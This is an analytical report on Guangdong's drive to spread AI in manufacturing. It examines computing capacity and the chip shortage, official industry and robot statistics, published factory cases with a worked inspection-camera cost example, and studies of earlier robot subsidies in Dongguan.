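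The main difficulty is the mix of chips. Software written for Nvidia's chips often needs adapting before it runs well on Huawei's, so the platform can't send every job to the nearest idle machine. The institute also lists network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply and demand among the industry's problems. Lin's report on the opening doesn't give the number of users or completed jobs.

Shaoguan opened a "token factory" on the same day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and providers charge by the number processed. A manufacturer that buys tokens can use a finished model without running its own chips. This is probably the simplest option for a company without technical staff, but the 2024 voucher rules predate it, and it is unclear whether they would cover the cost. Alternatively, manufacturers can buy low-cost computing from Dongguan's municipal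 centre for large models, which was built with Huawei, Pan reports.

### The chip shortage

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It has also changed the rules on particular Nvidia chips several times, so a data centre operator in Guangdong can't be sure that a foreign chip on sale today will still be available next year.

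In the November plan, provincial officials call for narrowing the "generational gap" in performance between a single Chinese chip and the best foreign ones, as Yicai (2026) reported. They also encourage computing centres to use Chinese chips first, but the plan allows private operators to keep the Nvidia chips they have. National purchasing rules for state-funded centres can be stricter.

Many operators are already buying Chinese chips. Alibaba and China Telecom opened a centre in Shaoguan with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips and plans for up to 100,000, according to Macao News' *China Telecom and Alibaba launch major AI data centre in Guangdong* (2026). China Unicom uses only Chinese chips in the clusters it runs for itself in Shaoguan.

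Huawei compensates for the gap by connecting many chips so closely that they work like one large computer, which it calls a supernode. The Ascend 384 supernode links 384 chips. In January, Governor Meng listed it among the areas where the province had made "important progress" in 2025. In July 2026, Shaoguan opened a cluster of 30 Ascend supernodes to train Chinese models on Chinese chips. If each supernode has 384 chips, the cluster has 11,520.

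This approach works, but if a Chinese chip does a third of the work of a foreign one, an operator needs three times as many chips, the cables to connect them, and probably more electricity to get the same result. Shaoguan's cheap electricity therefore becomes more valuable as the gap between Chinese and foreign chips widens.

Connecting more chips also requires making enough of them. A chip company needs specialised machines to print and etch the circuits, and design software to arrange billions of transistors. Foreign companies have long dominated both markets, which is why Qin Weizhong, Shenzhen's mayor, asked in March for Chinese chipmaking equipment and design software as well as Chinese clusters. A cluster "built entirely with advanced Chinese chips" could still depend on foreign machines to make those chips. Meng reported progress on design software too, but gave no figures for either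 technology.

Pan quotes an AI expert, Guo Tao, who believes Huawei's advances have eased the shortage enough for small companies to take part in AI. But two months later, Zheng told Fu that many companies were short of computing power and that a few providers had temporarily restricted their services. He said China was building plenty of capacity overall, but there was a scarcity of good capacity that customers could use immediately and close to their business. His account fits Shaoguan's figures better, because Shaoguan has space for many more servers and a long list of orders still to fill.

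### Does a factory need these chips?

A shortage could therefore make the plan's computing targets harder to meet. It is less likely to stop factories from using AI to inspect products, because inspection models need very little computing power.

ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition model from 2015, needs about 8 billion calculations to examine one small picture. If a camera takes 20 photographs a second and software cuts each into 50 small pictures, the model must examine 1,000 pictures a second. That takes 8 trillion calculations a second, or 0.008 petaflops. Even if the chips spent only a third of their time on useful work, one petaflop would be enough for about 40 cameras. At that rate, Shaoguan's 51,000 petaflops could serve around 2 million cameras, or 27 for each of Guangdong's 76,000 larger industrial enterprises.

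No factory would send all its pictures to Shaoguan. Newer models can be much larger than ResNet-50, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion holds even for a model ten times the size. A modest chip beside the production line is enough, and it can be an older Chinese or foreign one. Most production scheduling needs even less computing power, since conventional planning software runs on ordinary office servers.

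The argument is weaker for the more ambitious parts of the plan. Training a large industry model takes many advanced chips for weeks, and a humanoid robot may need long training in simulation before it can work. Agents are the most important case for ordinary companies. An agent that reads an order, checks the stock, compares suppliers and writes a reply may call a large language model dozens of times. One small firm would use little computing power this way, but tens of thousands of firms running agents all day would compete with Tencent and Alibaba for the same chips.

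The chip shortage threatens Guangdong's AI companies and its capacity targets first. Manufacturers would mainly pay more for agents and large models, and their inspection cameras would keep working as before. If the province's factories mostly want cameras and better schedules for the next few years, a lack of usable data and technical staff will probably hold them back more than a lack of chips.

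## What the official statistics show

Guangdong's regular statistics provide much better coverage of the companies that sell AI than of the factories that use it. The core AI industry, the official category for firms that make AI chips, models, software and devices, grew from over 220 billion yuan in 2024 to over 300 billion (about $44 billion) in 2025. Industry as a whole grew slowly in 2025 and about twice as fast in 2026. Much of the acceleration came from demand for AI hardware, which Guangdong's factories would probably have met even without an AI Plus plan.

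| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry (yuan) | Over 220 billion | Over 300 billion | "Over 300 billion" (September) |
| Core AI companies | – | Over 2,000 | – |
| Industrial robots made | 246,800 | 336,300 | Up 30.7% (January–October) |
| National "excellence-level" smart factories | – | 22 | 22 (September) |
| Industrial value added | – | Up 3.0% | Up 6.1% (January–October) |
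| GDP | Up 3.4% (January–September) | Up 3.9% | Up 4.6% (January–September) |

Industrial value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on materials, parts and outside services. The figures cover only enterprises above designated size, and statisticians adjust the growth rates for price changes.

### Over 300 billion yuan

The 2024 total comes from the province's industry department, which put that year's growth at about 25%, according to *Guangdong's manufacturing sector transitions from digitalization to intelligence* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). Wu Shiwen, a deputy director of the provincial planning commission, gave visiting journalists the 2025 figure in June 2026. *Guangdong's AI industry exceeds 300 billion yuan, grows over 40 percent* (Li and Zheng, 2026) reports that he put growth at over 40% and Guangdong's share of the national industry at about a quarter.

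In 2023, Guangdong aimed to have a core AI industry of over 300 billion yuan and more than 2,000 AI companies by 2025, 鉅亨網 reported. Shenzhen Government Online reported in April 2026 that the province had passed both targets by the end of 2025.

The interim figures are less consistent. In April 2025 the industry department announced a core AI industry of over 220 billion yuan "as of the first quarter", according to Newsgd's *Guangdong's industrial robot production surges 31.1% in Q1*. That was almost certainly the total for 2024, because the department later counted just over 100 billion for January to May, according to Newsgd's *Guangdong contributes over 40% of China's industrial robot output from Jan-May 2025*. At that pace, the total for the year would have been about 240 billion. To reach 300 billion, AI companies would have had to sell about 43% more per month from June to December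 than in the first five months. Officials still called the 300 billion a projection at a press conference on 6 February 2026, according to Newsgd's *Guangdong leads China in industrial robot production for six consecutive years*.

A strong second half is plausible, since electronics companies often sell more towards the end of the year and demand for AI servers was rising. But officials have said only that the result was "over" the target, so it could be 301 billion or 320 billion. In September 2026, China News Service's *广东省人工智能核心产业规模突破3000亿元* (2026) still gave the current size as "over 300 billion", so this appears to be last year's total rather than a running count.

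The number of companies depends heavily on the category. The industry ministry counted over 6,600 core AI companies nationwide in the first half of 2026 (Wang Chen and Cao Xiaozheng, 2026, *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元*). Guangdong alone had over 160,000 "robot-related" enterprises in March 2025 (Newsgd, *What we can expect Guangdong's robotic industry to deliver*), about 80 times its number of core AI firms.

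Categories can also widen from one year to the next. Guangdong makes more than 40% of China's smartphones. If officials began to count AI phones as part of the core AI industry, the industry's reported size could jump even if phone sales stayed the same.

### How much 86 billion yuan matters

Guangdong's core AI industry grew 40%, from about 214 billion yuan to 300 billion, an increase of about 86 billion. (The published totals of 220 and 300 billion give growth of only 36%, but officials rounded both down.) Guangdong's industrial enterprises above designated size had revenue of over 19 trillion yuan in 2025. The increase equaled about 0.45% of that revenue, and the entire core AI industry about 1.6%.

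Even these percentages probably overstate the industry's weight in the economy. Officials report its "scale" (规模), which usually means sales or output value rather than value added. A company that buys parts for 80 yuan and sells the finished server for 100 has sales of 100 yuan but adds only 20 yuan of value. If the chips inside came from another Guangdong AI company, the total includes their value twice.

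If 30% of the extra 86 billion yuan was value added, that would be 26 billion, or about 5% of the roughly 550 billion yuan by which the province's GDP grew in 2025. The AI industry was too small to lift GDP growth to the province's 5% target. 北大汇丰智库, a think tank at Peking University's business school in Shenzhen, noted that growth missed the target although AI and robotics were expanding fast.

This calculation doesn't show whether the factories that use AI have gained from it. If a furniture maker pays 1 million yuan for a system that saves 3 million yuan of timber a year, the core AI industry's sales rise by 1 million. The saving appears in the furniture maker's value added, or in lower prices for its customers if competitors force it to pass the money on. The AI industry's sales rise by the same amount even if the system never works. A factory that adapts a free open-source model with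 its own engineers may save a good deal without adding to any AI company's sales.

A real gain from AI could also be too small to see in the provincial totals. Guangdong's industry and construction together produced 5.5 trillion yuan of value added in 2025, according to 环球网's *2025年广东GDP超14.58万亿元 同比增长3.9%*. If AI raised this by 1% over three years, the gain would be worth 55 billion yuan, a large return on the grants. But it would add only about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, while the industrial growth rate rose by three percentage points between 2025 and 2026.

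### Robots made and robots used

Guangdong's factories made 44,700 industrial robots in 2019 and more than seven times as many in 2025, when they accounted for 43.5% of national output. The unit totals for 2024 and 2025 imply growth of 36%, but Meng gave 31.2% in his work report. The industry department had announced the same rate for 2024, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong's industrial robot output exceeds 240,000 units in 2024* (2025).

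Someone may have carried the old rate over into the new report. A more ordinary explanation is that Chinese statisticians often revise the previous year's output, or change the group of firms they compare, before they calculate growth. For Meng's rate to be right, the 2024 total would have to be about 256,300 robots, about 9,500 more than the published figure. The department's rates during 2025, 31.1% for the first quarter and 33% for January to May, were closer to Meng's than to 36%.

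Growth continued in 2026, at 34.2% for the first three quarters, but the cumulative rate fell to 30.7% for the first ten months, according to National Business Daily's *广东：1—10月份全省规模以上工业增加值同比增长6.1%* (2026). Unless statisticians revised the earlier months, a drop that large means October's output was roughly the same as a year earlier, though one month is not enough to establish a trend.

Robot output is a poor measure of AI Plus mainly because it counts all robots made in Guangdong, including the many that go to other provinces or abroad. Zhang Yuting (2026) reports in *半年报里看广东新质生产力* that exports of industrial robots rose 16.8% by value in the first half of 2026. Many industrial robots also repeat a fixed program and use no AI. Service robot output is even less informative about factories, because most of the 15.18 million service robots the province made in 2025 were presumably household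 machines such as robot vacuum cleaners.

### Where the growth of 2026 came from

Guangdong's GDP growth for the first three quarters rose from 3.4% in 2024 (Newsgd, *Guangdong's GDP approaches 10 trillion yuan, with 3.4% growth in Q1-Q3 2024*) to 4.1% in 2025 (Newsgd, *Guangdong's economy holds steady in Jan-Sept 2025*) and 4.6% in 2026, the best rate for the period in five years (Lai Yuqing, 2026, *前三季度广东GDP同比增长4.6%，创五年来同期最高增速*). Xinhua reported in October that Guangdong had caught up with the national rate and was within its own target range of 4.5 to 5%. Industry was also growing faster than the 5.5% Meng had asked for.

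The electronics sector's value added rose 11.2% in the first three quarters, contributing 52.5% of total industrial growth, Long Yuemei (2026) reports in *广东前三季度高技术产品较快增长 工业机器人产量增长34.2%*. That share equals 3.2 percentage points of the 6.1% industrial growth.

Much of what the sector sold was equipment for data centres. Shenzhen's statistics bureau attributed over 90% of the city's industrial growth in the first half of 2026 to industries that benefited from the construction of AI computing capacity, according to 广东发布's *上半年广东21地市GDP全部正增长* (2026). 南方+'s *21地市全部正增长，广东经济活力从哪来？* (2026) reports that in Dongguan, demand for AI computing spread to makers of memory, circuit boards, power supplies and connectors.

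Company accounts fit this explanation. Foxconn Industrial Internet, a large maker of AI servers based in Shenzhen, earned 23.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 96% more than a year earlier. *上市粤企化身全球AI“卖铲人”* (Mo Jinrong and Xu Lili, 2026) compares such firms to the merchants who sold shovels in the California gold rush. Guangdong made 49.3% of China's servers in 2025. Some of the profits came from higher prices, particularly for memory chips, which were in short supply.

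AI is raising Guangdong's growth, but the best-documented way it does so is through hardware sales. A circuit-board factory can double its orders from server makers without using any AI itself. 北大汇丰智库 (2026) attributed the province's record first-quarter foreign trade to an upswing in the global electronics cycle and to demand for technology, and found that private investment was still weak.

The figures for the rest of industry are somewhat more encouraging for the plan. Electronics' contribution to growth implies that it makes up about 29% of industrial value added, and that Guangdong's other industries grew by about 4% in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4% in the whole of 2025. A successful AI Plus policy would produce such an improvement, but so would several other factors. Value added in car manufacturing rose 12.4%, helped by new models in Guangzhou. Special-purpose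 equipment rose 14%, but this category includes chipmaking machines, so part of the growth again came from AI hardware.

Growth was also very uneven. Yunfu, a small inland city that is not a centre of the AI industry, had the province's fastest industrial growth in the first three quarters, at 19%. In the first half of the year, industrial value added grew in only 14 of Guangdong's 21 cities. The April action plan applies to all 21 and was only a few months old, so it can hardly explain the differences.

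### What counts as using AI

An adoption rate seems to answer the question that sales and robot output leave open. But the answer depends on what officials count as use, and Guangdong's own figures show how large the difference can be:

| What officials count | Number | Relative to 76,000 larger industrial firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firms that have undergone digital transformation | Over 55,000 | 72% |
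| Provincial "advanced-level" smart factories | 383 | 0.5% |
| National "excellence-level" smart factories | 22 | 0.03% |
| Global "lighthouse" factories | 10 | 0.01% |

The lighthouse total is from January 2026 and the others are from September. The World Economic Forum gives the lighthouse title to factories it considers leaders in digital manufacturing. Guangdong also has more than 400 "lighthouse-style" (灯塔式) benchmark projects, which include 5G factories. The two categories could be confused because their names are similar, but there are about forty times as many lighthouse-style projects as lighthouse factories.

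None of these categories measures AI use. Counting every digitally transformed company as an AI user would already put Guangdong's factories above 70%, the State Council's adoption figure for 2027. Counting only advanced-level smart factories would put the rate at around half a percent. The true share is probably far from both, because many factories with inspection cameras that use AI have no smart-factory title, and many of the 55,000 transformed companies may use no AI at all.

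The adoption rate also depends on how it is weighted. If only the ten largest of 100 factories use AI, and those ten make 60% of the goods, the rate is 10% by number of factories and 60% by output. Both figures are correct, but the second gives little weight to the small manufacturers that most need help. Frequency of use matters as well, because a manager who tried a chatbot once and a manager whose plant inspects every part with AI could both answer yes to the same survey question.

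Technical standards could help with part of this. Yao Jia, an official at the industry ministry, said in November 2026 that China had worked through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to publish international standards for AI defect detection and machine fault diagnosis. A survey could count a factory as an AI user only if the factory runs a system that meets one of these standards on a working production line.

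### Figures that would show success

The best evidence of whether the plan works would come from industries that buy AI but don't sell it, such as furniture, toys, food and clothing. If it works, value added per worker in these industries should rise faster than it did before, and faster than in the same industries in provinces where factories use less AI. The comparison with other provinces is needed because a recovery in exports or consumer spending would raise productivity everywhere.

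China already publishes a broad version of this measure: labour productivity, which is GDP at 2020 prices divided by the number of people employed. The National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026) puts it at 184,413 yuan per worker in 2025, up 6.1%. GDP grew 5%, so about one point of the productivity gain came from a smaller workforce. Anyone using the series to judge AI's effect would have to separate factories that produced more from factories that only employed fewer people.

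Profits are a useful second check because an AI system that saves materials or reduces faulty goods should raise profit as a share of revenue. Revenue alone can mislead, as local figures show. From January to August 2026, larger industrial firms in Meizhou, in the province's north-east, increased their revenue by 27.4% but their profits by only 22.9%, so their margins shrank. In Yunfu, profits rose 75% on a 39.3% increase in revenue. Linking either result to AI would require data on which firms used it.

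Statisticians could add a few fixed questions to the returns that the 76,000 larger firms already file, asking whether the firm uses AI in production, for what share of output, and since when. They could then compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that adopted it later.

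## What the published factory cases show

Until statisticians ask factories such questions, the most detailed information on AI at work in Guangdong comes from cases that companies and officials publish. These cases describe AI sorting soybeans, planning container loads and looking for flaws a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. Most leave out the numbers a factory owner would need to decide whether to buy the same system.

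### How a project becomes a case

The province's collections have grown quickly:

- **October 2024:** a first batch of 66 typical AI cases, which came out at an industry conference in Guangzhou, according to *How is general AI being established in Guangdong?*
- **April 2025:** 50 devices, industry models and software solutions on the industry department's *人工智能终端产品、行业大模型和应用解决方案名单（第一批）* (2025)
- **27 April 2026:** 23 cases at the first matchmaking conference in Shenzhen, along with a compilation of more than 400 entries
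- **22 September 2026:** 15 cases at the second conference, in Guangzhou
- **24 November 2026:** the first 200 cases of a planned 1,000

The drive to collect 1,000 AI cases was under way by 10 October, according to 南方财经's *广东AI赋能千行百业 1000个案例火热征集中！* (2026). The first 200, from ten fields, came out six weeks later, according to 南方财经's *广东AI赋能千行百业首批200个案例发布，洞察十大领域新场景* (2026).

Many entries in such collections are not factory cases. The compilation from the Shenzhen conference listed technologies and products alongside "application scenario needs", which come from customers still looking for a supplier. The 50 entries of April 2025 include an indoor drone, a 3D screen that works without glasses, and a computer mouse that reads brain signals. An earlier national list, *人工智能赋能新型工业化典型应用案例名单*, opens with Huawei's Ascend processor, which Huawei submitted and Shenzhen's industry bureau recommended.

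Companies usually nominate themselves. In November 2025 the industry department issued *关于开展2025年人工智能典型案例征集工作的通知* (2025), which invited entries for a national collection of AI cases. Applicants had less than three weeks to file online, and each could lead up to five entries. City bureaus checked the applications, and the province sent the recommended ones to MIIT. The ministry's 2025 list had 285 cases after expert review and a public notice period, according to Haibao News' *16 Cases in Shandong Included in MIIT's List of Typical AI Application* (2026).

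The department's rules required a project to be already in place and to have produced results. Abandoned projects can't qualify, so readers can't infer from the number of cases how many projects failed. If one in twenty of Guangdong's 76,000 larger industrial firms had tried an AI project and two-thirds of those projects had failed, more than 1,200 would still have succeeded, enough to fill the new collection.

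Companies also have a commercial reason to apply. When the industry department published its 50 products and models, it asked the cities to publicise, promote and support them.

### Circuit boards, soybeans and shipping containers

Five companies' cases show how much the published detail varies:

| Company | Job | Earlier method | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartMore | Inspecting tiny components | Not given | "High-precision" checks at micron level |
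| JLC | Making circuit boards to order | Not given | Over 40,000 orders a day |
| Haitian | Sorting soybeans | People and machines | AI checks every bean |
| TCL | Planning container loads | 30 minutes per container | Under 30 seconds |
| Mindray | Monitoring critically ill patients | Records took about 30 times as long | Records in one minute; shock warnings up to six hours ahead |

The figures come from the companies or from conference publicity, and none of the published accounts names an outside body that measured them.

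SmartMore, which sells AI to manufacturers, presented an inspection robot at the Shenzhen conference that runs on IndustryGPT, a large model for industrial use, Shenzhen Government Online reported. The robot checks components for flaws measured in microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. If each pixel covers one micron, a 12-megapixel photograph covers only 4 by 3 millimetres, so a component of 4 by 3 centimetres would need 100 photographs.

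A well-run factory makes few faulty parts, so an ordinary inspection model has few examples to learn from. A large model could help because it may need fewer examples of each flaw. But the conference report doesn't include the share of flaws the robot finds or the share of good parts it wrongly rejects.

JLC, which makes circuit boards to order, receives an order about every two seconds around the clock. Its customers include more than 1,000 universities and research institutions, and a laboratory may want only a handful of boards for a prototype. A factory with such customers has to check each design for mistakes, fit boards from different orders onto one panel to save material, and schedule the machines. Planners could not do this by hand at JLC's volume, so the case is good evidence that automation works there. It is weaker evidence for AI, because conventional software can do much of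 this work. There is also no earlier figure to compare with the total of 40,000 orders.

At the soy sauce maker Haitian's plant in Foshan, people and machines used to sort the soybeans. Huang Shuliang, a chief engineer at the company, told Li Gang and colleagues that a camera now photographs each bean and AI selects those of the right colour, size and shape. The company calls this "bean face recognition". A soybean weighs about a fifth of a gram, so a tonne contains around five million of them, and the system's speed matters more than its sophistication.

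Rejecting a good bean also costs almost nothing, so Haitian can sort strictly. But optical sorters for rice and beans are decades old, and the published account includes no figures on wages, waste or sauce quality to show how much the new system improved on older sorters.

TCL, which makes televisions and appliances, offers a clearer comparison. Its software plans how to fit boxes of different sizes into a shipping container, and the World Economic Forum listed it among notable AI applications in June 2026. Fitting more goods into each container probably saves more money than reducing planning time. If a planner costs 50 yuan an hour, saving half an hour is worth 25 yuan. If shipping a container costs 15,000 yuan, fitting in 2% more goods is worth about 300 yuan. TCL could make a stronger case by publishing how full its containers were before and after it introduced the software.

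The online retailer Shein is a prominent example in clothing, but the published account has even less detail. Its founder, Xu Yangtian, said in February 2026 that the company uses data to connect customer demand with its supply chain, according to *Guangdong targets 'smart' industries* (Zheng, 2026). Xu promised more than 10 billion yuan for a supply-chain headquarters. Zheng reports no measured result for the factories that sew the clothes.

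### When an inspection camera pays for itself

Five of the nine industry categories in the department's 2025 call, from steel to explosives, include some form of quality inspection. A camera system can miss a defect, so that a faulty part reaches a customer, or it can raise a false alarm and reject a good part.

A made-up factory in Dongguan shows how these errors affect the cost. It produces 10 million plastic casings a year, and every number here is an assumption:

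- 1% of the casings, or 100,000, are faulty.
- A faulty casing that reaches a customer costs the factory 20 yuan in returns and replacements.
- Throwing away a good casing wastes 3 yuan.
- The factory has eight inspectors, who each cost 80,000 yuan a year. With cameras, it would keep two.
- The system costs 1.5 million yuan, lasts five years and needs 150,000 yuan of upkeep a year.

The inspectors miss 15% of the faulty casings and reject 0.5% of the good ones. The factory is considering two camera systems that each miss 5% of the faulty casings. One rejects 0.5% of the good casings and the other rejects 2%.

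| Yearly cost (yuan) | Inspectors only | Camera with 0.5% false alarms | Camera with 2% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wages | 640,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Equipment and upkeep | 0 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| Missed defects | 300,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| False alarms | 148,500 | 148,500 | 594,000 |
| **Total** | **1,088,500** | **858,500** | **1,304,000** |

The camera with fewer false alarms saves 230,000 yuan (about $33,000) a year and pays for itself in just under three years. The other loses more than 200,000 yuan a year. A camera would break even at a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%.

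The loss-making camera judges 98% of casings correctly, so a salesperson could truthfully call it 98% accurate. But a camera that passed every casing would be 99% accurate, because only 1% of casings are defective. About two-thirds of the casings that the loss-making camera rejects are good.

The factory could still save money with this camera by having its two remaining inspectors recheck every casing the camera rejects. At ten seconds each, the 293,000 rejected casings would take them about 800 hours a year. If they made no mistakes, the total cost would fall to 710,000 yuan, less than with the better camera and no recheck. But inspectors who know that most rejected casings are sound may stop looking carefully. If they let a tenth of the real faults through, the total cost would rise to 900,000 yuan.

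The result for the better camera also depends on the other assumptions:

- **Defect rate:** if only 0.1% of casings were faulty, the yearly saving would fall to 50,000 yuan.
- **Wages:** if an inspector cost less than about 42,000 yuan a year, the system would lose money.
- **Cost of a missed defect:** at 500 yuan, which is plausible for a car part, fewer missed defects alone would save 5 million yuan a year.
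- **Volume:** a factory with 2 million casings and two inspectors would spend about 250,000 yuan a year on inspection and its errors. The camera's equipment and upkeep alone would cost 450,000.

The last point matters most for Guangdong's small manufacturers. Li Hong (2026), in the newspaper commentary *AI赋能助力广东制造“粤”上“智造”新台阶*, writes that a lack of money, technology and skilled staff has slowed AI adoption at some of them. But the small factory in this example would be right to wait even if it had the money. Its system also wouldn't qualify for a provincial grant, because the price is far below the minimum project size.

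A cheaper system could change the answer. In May 2026 Guangzhou's Haizhu district opened an online market for AI projects with 49 orders worth just over 13 million yuan in total (Wei, 2026, *Guangzhou's Haizhu launches AI scene trading platform*). The average order was about 265,000 yuan (roughly $38,000), though the orders are not necessarily for inspection or for factories. If the small factory could buy a suitable camera system at that price, spend 30,000 yuan a year on upkeep, and manage with one inspector, it would save about 37,000 yuan a year.

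The inspection camera's records can also help engineers find the mould or machine that causes faults, a benefit the table leaves out. If engineers halved the defect rate, the factory would throw away about 50,000 fewer casings a year and save another 150,000 yuan. Li Hong credits machine vision with a large fall in the share of faulty products. Because a camera only detects faults, that fall would require someone to fix the cause, unless the claim refers only to products that reach customers.

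### Alarms in intensive care

Both kinds of error are more serious in a hospital. Mindray, a medical equipment maker in Shenzhen, has developed a large language model for critical care that Shenzhen Government Online describes as the world's first in clinical use. It monitors patients around the clock, writes medical records and warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection.

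The claim about records is easy to check by timing the work. If the model drafts a record in one minute and is 30 times as fast as a doctor, the doctor used to need about half an hour. If the doctor then spends five minutes reading and correcting the draft, the whole job takes six minutes. That is five times as fast as before, which would still help considerably on a busy ward.

The warnings are harder to judge. "Up to six hours" is the longest lead time, and the typical one could be much shorter. False alarms matter too. If 50 of 1,000 patients went into septic shock, and the model warned doctors about 40 of them and about 10% of the other 950, then 95 of the 135 warnings would be false. That might be acceptable if early treatment saved lives, but showing that it did would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors didn't have the model.

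### What visitors and sellers report

Li Gang and colleagues heard about the soybean and container cases on an organised press tour of Guangdong from 29 June to 4 July 2026. Reporters on such a tour can confirm that a system exists and ask the engineers how it works, but they can't find out in a few hours how often the line stops or whether operators switch the system off after the visitors leave. A reporter who returned alone six months later and talked to the operators would probably learn more about both.

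The tour also included companies outside ordinary manufacturing. At Akeso, a drug maker in Zhongshan, co-founder Li Baiyong said the company had invested heavily in AI and that the returns were also large. Li Gang and colleagues give no figures for either.

The article's account of XAG, a Guangzhou maker of farm equipment, shows how loosely people use the term AI. A farmer sends an instruction from a phone, valves open in the field, and pipes deliver a measured amount of water and fertiliser. This is a useful form of remote control, though the company may well use AI elsewhere in the system. The industry department's grants are also open to older technology.

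Companies that sell AI services report the largest gains. Li Shuhao of Tec-Do told Wang that an unnamed factory, which used to make goods for international brands, had used AI marketing to find customers in South-East Asia and elsewhere. Within two or three years, Li said, its sales had tripled and its profit margin was three to four times as high. Those figures imply that its profit rose at least ninefold. Some of the improvement probably came from the change of business, because a factory can usually charge more when it finds its own customers than when it makes goods for other brands.

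Zhou Jiafeng, a vice-president of the AI company iFlytek, told Wang that pupils at a Guangzhou secondary school had mastered 50% of the material before it introduced AI marking and personalised exercises, and 90% afterwards. Pupils learn during a school year anyway, so the school would need to compare them with a similar class that didn't use the software to know how much it had helped.

Factories have the same problem if they change suppliers or machines in the year they install AI. A company with several similar production lines could install the system on half of them and compare the two groups' results for six months. The lines would share management and customers, so the comparison would be fairer than one between different companies.

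A system that works on one production line may not work on another. Wang describes a slow and expensive process, from technical tests and a model site to a small rollout and finally a product for wide sale. A successful model site could enter a case collection long before the supplier can install the system cheaply in another factory with different lighting, machines and products. Pilot-testing bases are supposed to reduce that cost. In September 2026 the base for consumer products offered ready-made AI packages for six kinds of device: designer toys, glasses, door locks, earphones, PCs and smart screens. These packages put AI into the products, so a toy maker would still need something else for its production line.

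### What a buyer can learn from the cases

The cases are most reliable as evidence of what is technically possible. One working line at Haitian shows that AI can sort beans on an industrial scale, even if many other projects failed. A company that dries fruit or roasts nuts could therefore reasonably ask a supplier for a trial on its own fruit or nuts.

The cases also suggest that AI suits narrow tasks that a factory repeats all the time and whose results staff can check quickly, such as sorting beans and loading containers. Chen Zhanyuan, a deputy general manager at TCL, told Li Gang and colleagues that the company uses AI to solve small problems one by one and expects the solutions to add up. This approach is less ambitious than the April action plan's goal of putting AI into every stage of manufacturing, but it is probably better for most factories.

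Humanoid robots attract more attention, and at the September conference one was packing popcorn. Ye Zhipeng, the marketing director of a Guangzhou robot maker, told Wang that his company had orders for several hundred. He listed hotels, supermarkets, restaurants and elderly care homes as their workplaces, but no production lines.

Orders and contracts are better evidence of demand than showcases, because a customer has agreed to something. Huang Xuhao and Liu Shiqiang (2026) report in *首批国家标志性重大应用场景项目出炉* that a permanent showroom for the Greater Bay Area had published 277 requests from customers and 47 offers from suppliers by October 2026, and had led to more than 60 partnerships. If each partnership answered one request, over a fifth of the customers had found a supplier. The showroom also covers fields such as energy storage and ocean technology, so the number of partnerships involving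 AI in factories must be smaller.

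## What studies of earlier robot and subsidy programmes found

Guangdong's 2026 plan is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on factories. The April action plan was less than eight months old in early December, and the 2026 round of provincial grants went to projects that companies had already finished by July 2025. But local governments in Guangdong have been paying factories to automate since 2014, and economists and sociologists have studied the results. Their research is more useful for judging whether subsidies change what companies do and what happens to the workers, but it can't show how well today's AI works because it mostly covers robots and other machines between 2007 and 2018.

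### Dongguan's drive to replace people with machines

In 2014 Dongguan's government set up a fund to help companies "replace humans with robots" (机器换人), a slogan that had appeared in official publications since 2012, according to Wu and Sun's *Little to Lose* (2025). The city had more than 80,000 manufacturers. Their export orders had fallen in the 2008 financial crisis, and wages were rising. The fund was worth 200 million yuan (about $30 million) a year, and its immediate goal was to raise output per worker from 80,000 yuan to more than 110,000, according to Sharif and Huang's *Upgrading the Workshop of the World*. A "workerless factory" that opened in Dongguan in 2015 made headlines in China's major newspapers, according to Huang's *Replacing Humans with Machines*.

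By the end of 2015, 1,262 companies had applied for the money. They had invested over 10 billion yuan and cut 71,000 jobs, according to a People's Daily article quoted in *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019). Even if the city had paid out two full years of the fund by then, the 400 million yuan would have covered only about 4% of that investment.

Cheng and colleagues write that the province put together a $150 billion fund for automation and robotics in 2015. That was about an eighth of Guangdong's GDP at the time, so it almost certainly included companies' own planned spending, like the 20 billion yuan in the 2025 manufacturing plan.

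He Yu, then a deputy mayor of Dongguan, said that more than 75% of the companies had kept the same number of workers or hired more. If the other companies had cut all 71,000 jobs, they would have lost at least 225 each on average. The city more probably counted the positions that machines took over, including those of workers who moved to another job in the same factory.

### Who bought robots, and why

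The best early survey is the China Employer-Employee Survey, which began in Guangdong in 2015 and added the inland province of Hubei a year later. The researchers chose districts and then factories at random, giving larger employers a higher chance of selection. Of the 1,326 eligible firms, 1,115 (84%) took part.

Only 8.6% of the surveyed firms, or about 96, used robots in 2015. Of those, 15%, or about 14 firms, had received a subsidy to buy them. Wu and Sun later wrote that government policy had contributed to these firms' decision, but the survey asked only whether they had received the money, and some would surely have bought robots anyway.

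Cheng and colleagues then compared firms in the same province and industry to see which characteristics went with robot use. For most characteristics, the table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, roughly the step from an average firm to one that ranks above five-sixths of the others:

| Characteristic | Change in the likelihood of using robots (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| More workers | +8.3 |
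| More capital per worker | +3.7 |
| Higher wage costs | +3.1 |
| More workers leaving voluntarily | +2.7 |
| Chief executive is a Party member | +2.4 (imprecise) |
| More manual work | +1.5 |
| Higher defect rate | +0.3 (no clear link) |

These are correlations from a single year, but they fit the explanation that companies bought robots because workers were expensive and kept leaving. On average, 31% of a firm's workforce left voluntarily each year. Company size mattered most. Quality seems to have mattered less than labour, since firms with more faulty products were no more likely to have robots.

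Wu and Sun surveyed more than 600 firms and 2,445 production workers in 19 Guangdong cities a few years later. In their sample, 43% of firms had acquired new automation technology, and 36% of workers said their department had introduced industrial robots. These figures are not evidence of a fivefold rise in robot use, because "automation technology" covers far more than robots and local officials distributed the questionnaires to firms that met quotas for industry, size and ownership. The researchers acknowledge that this sample cannot be representative.

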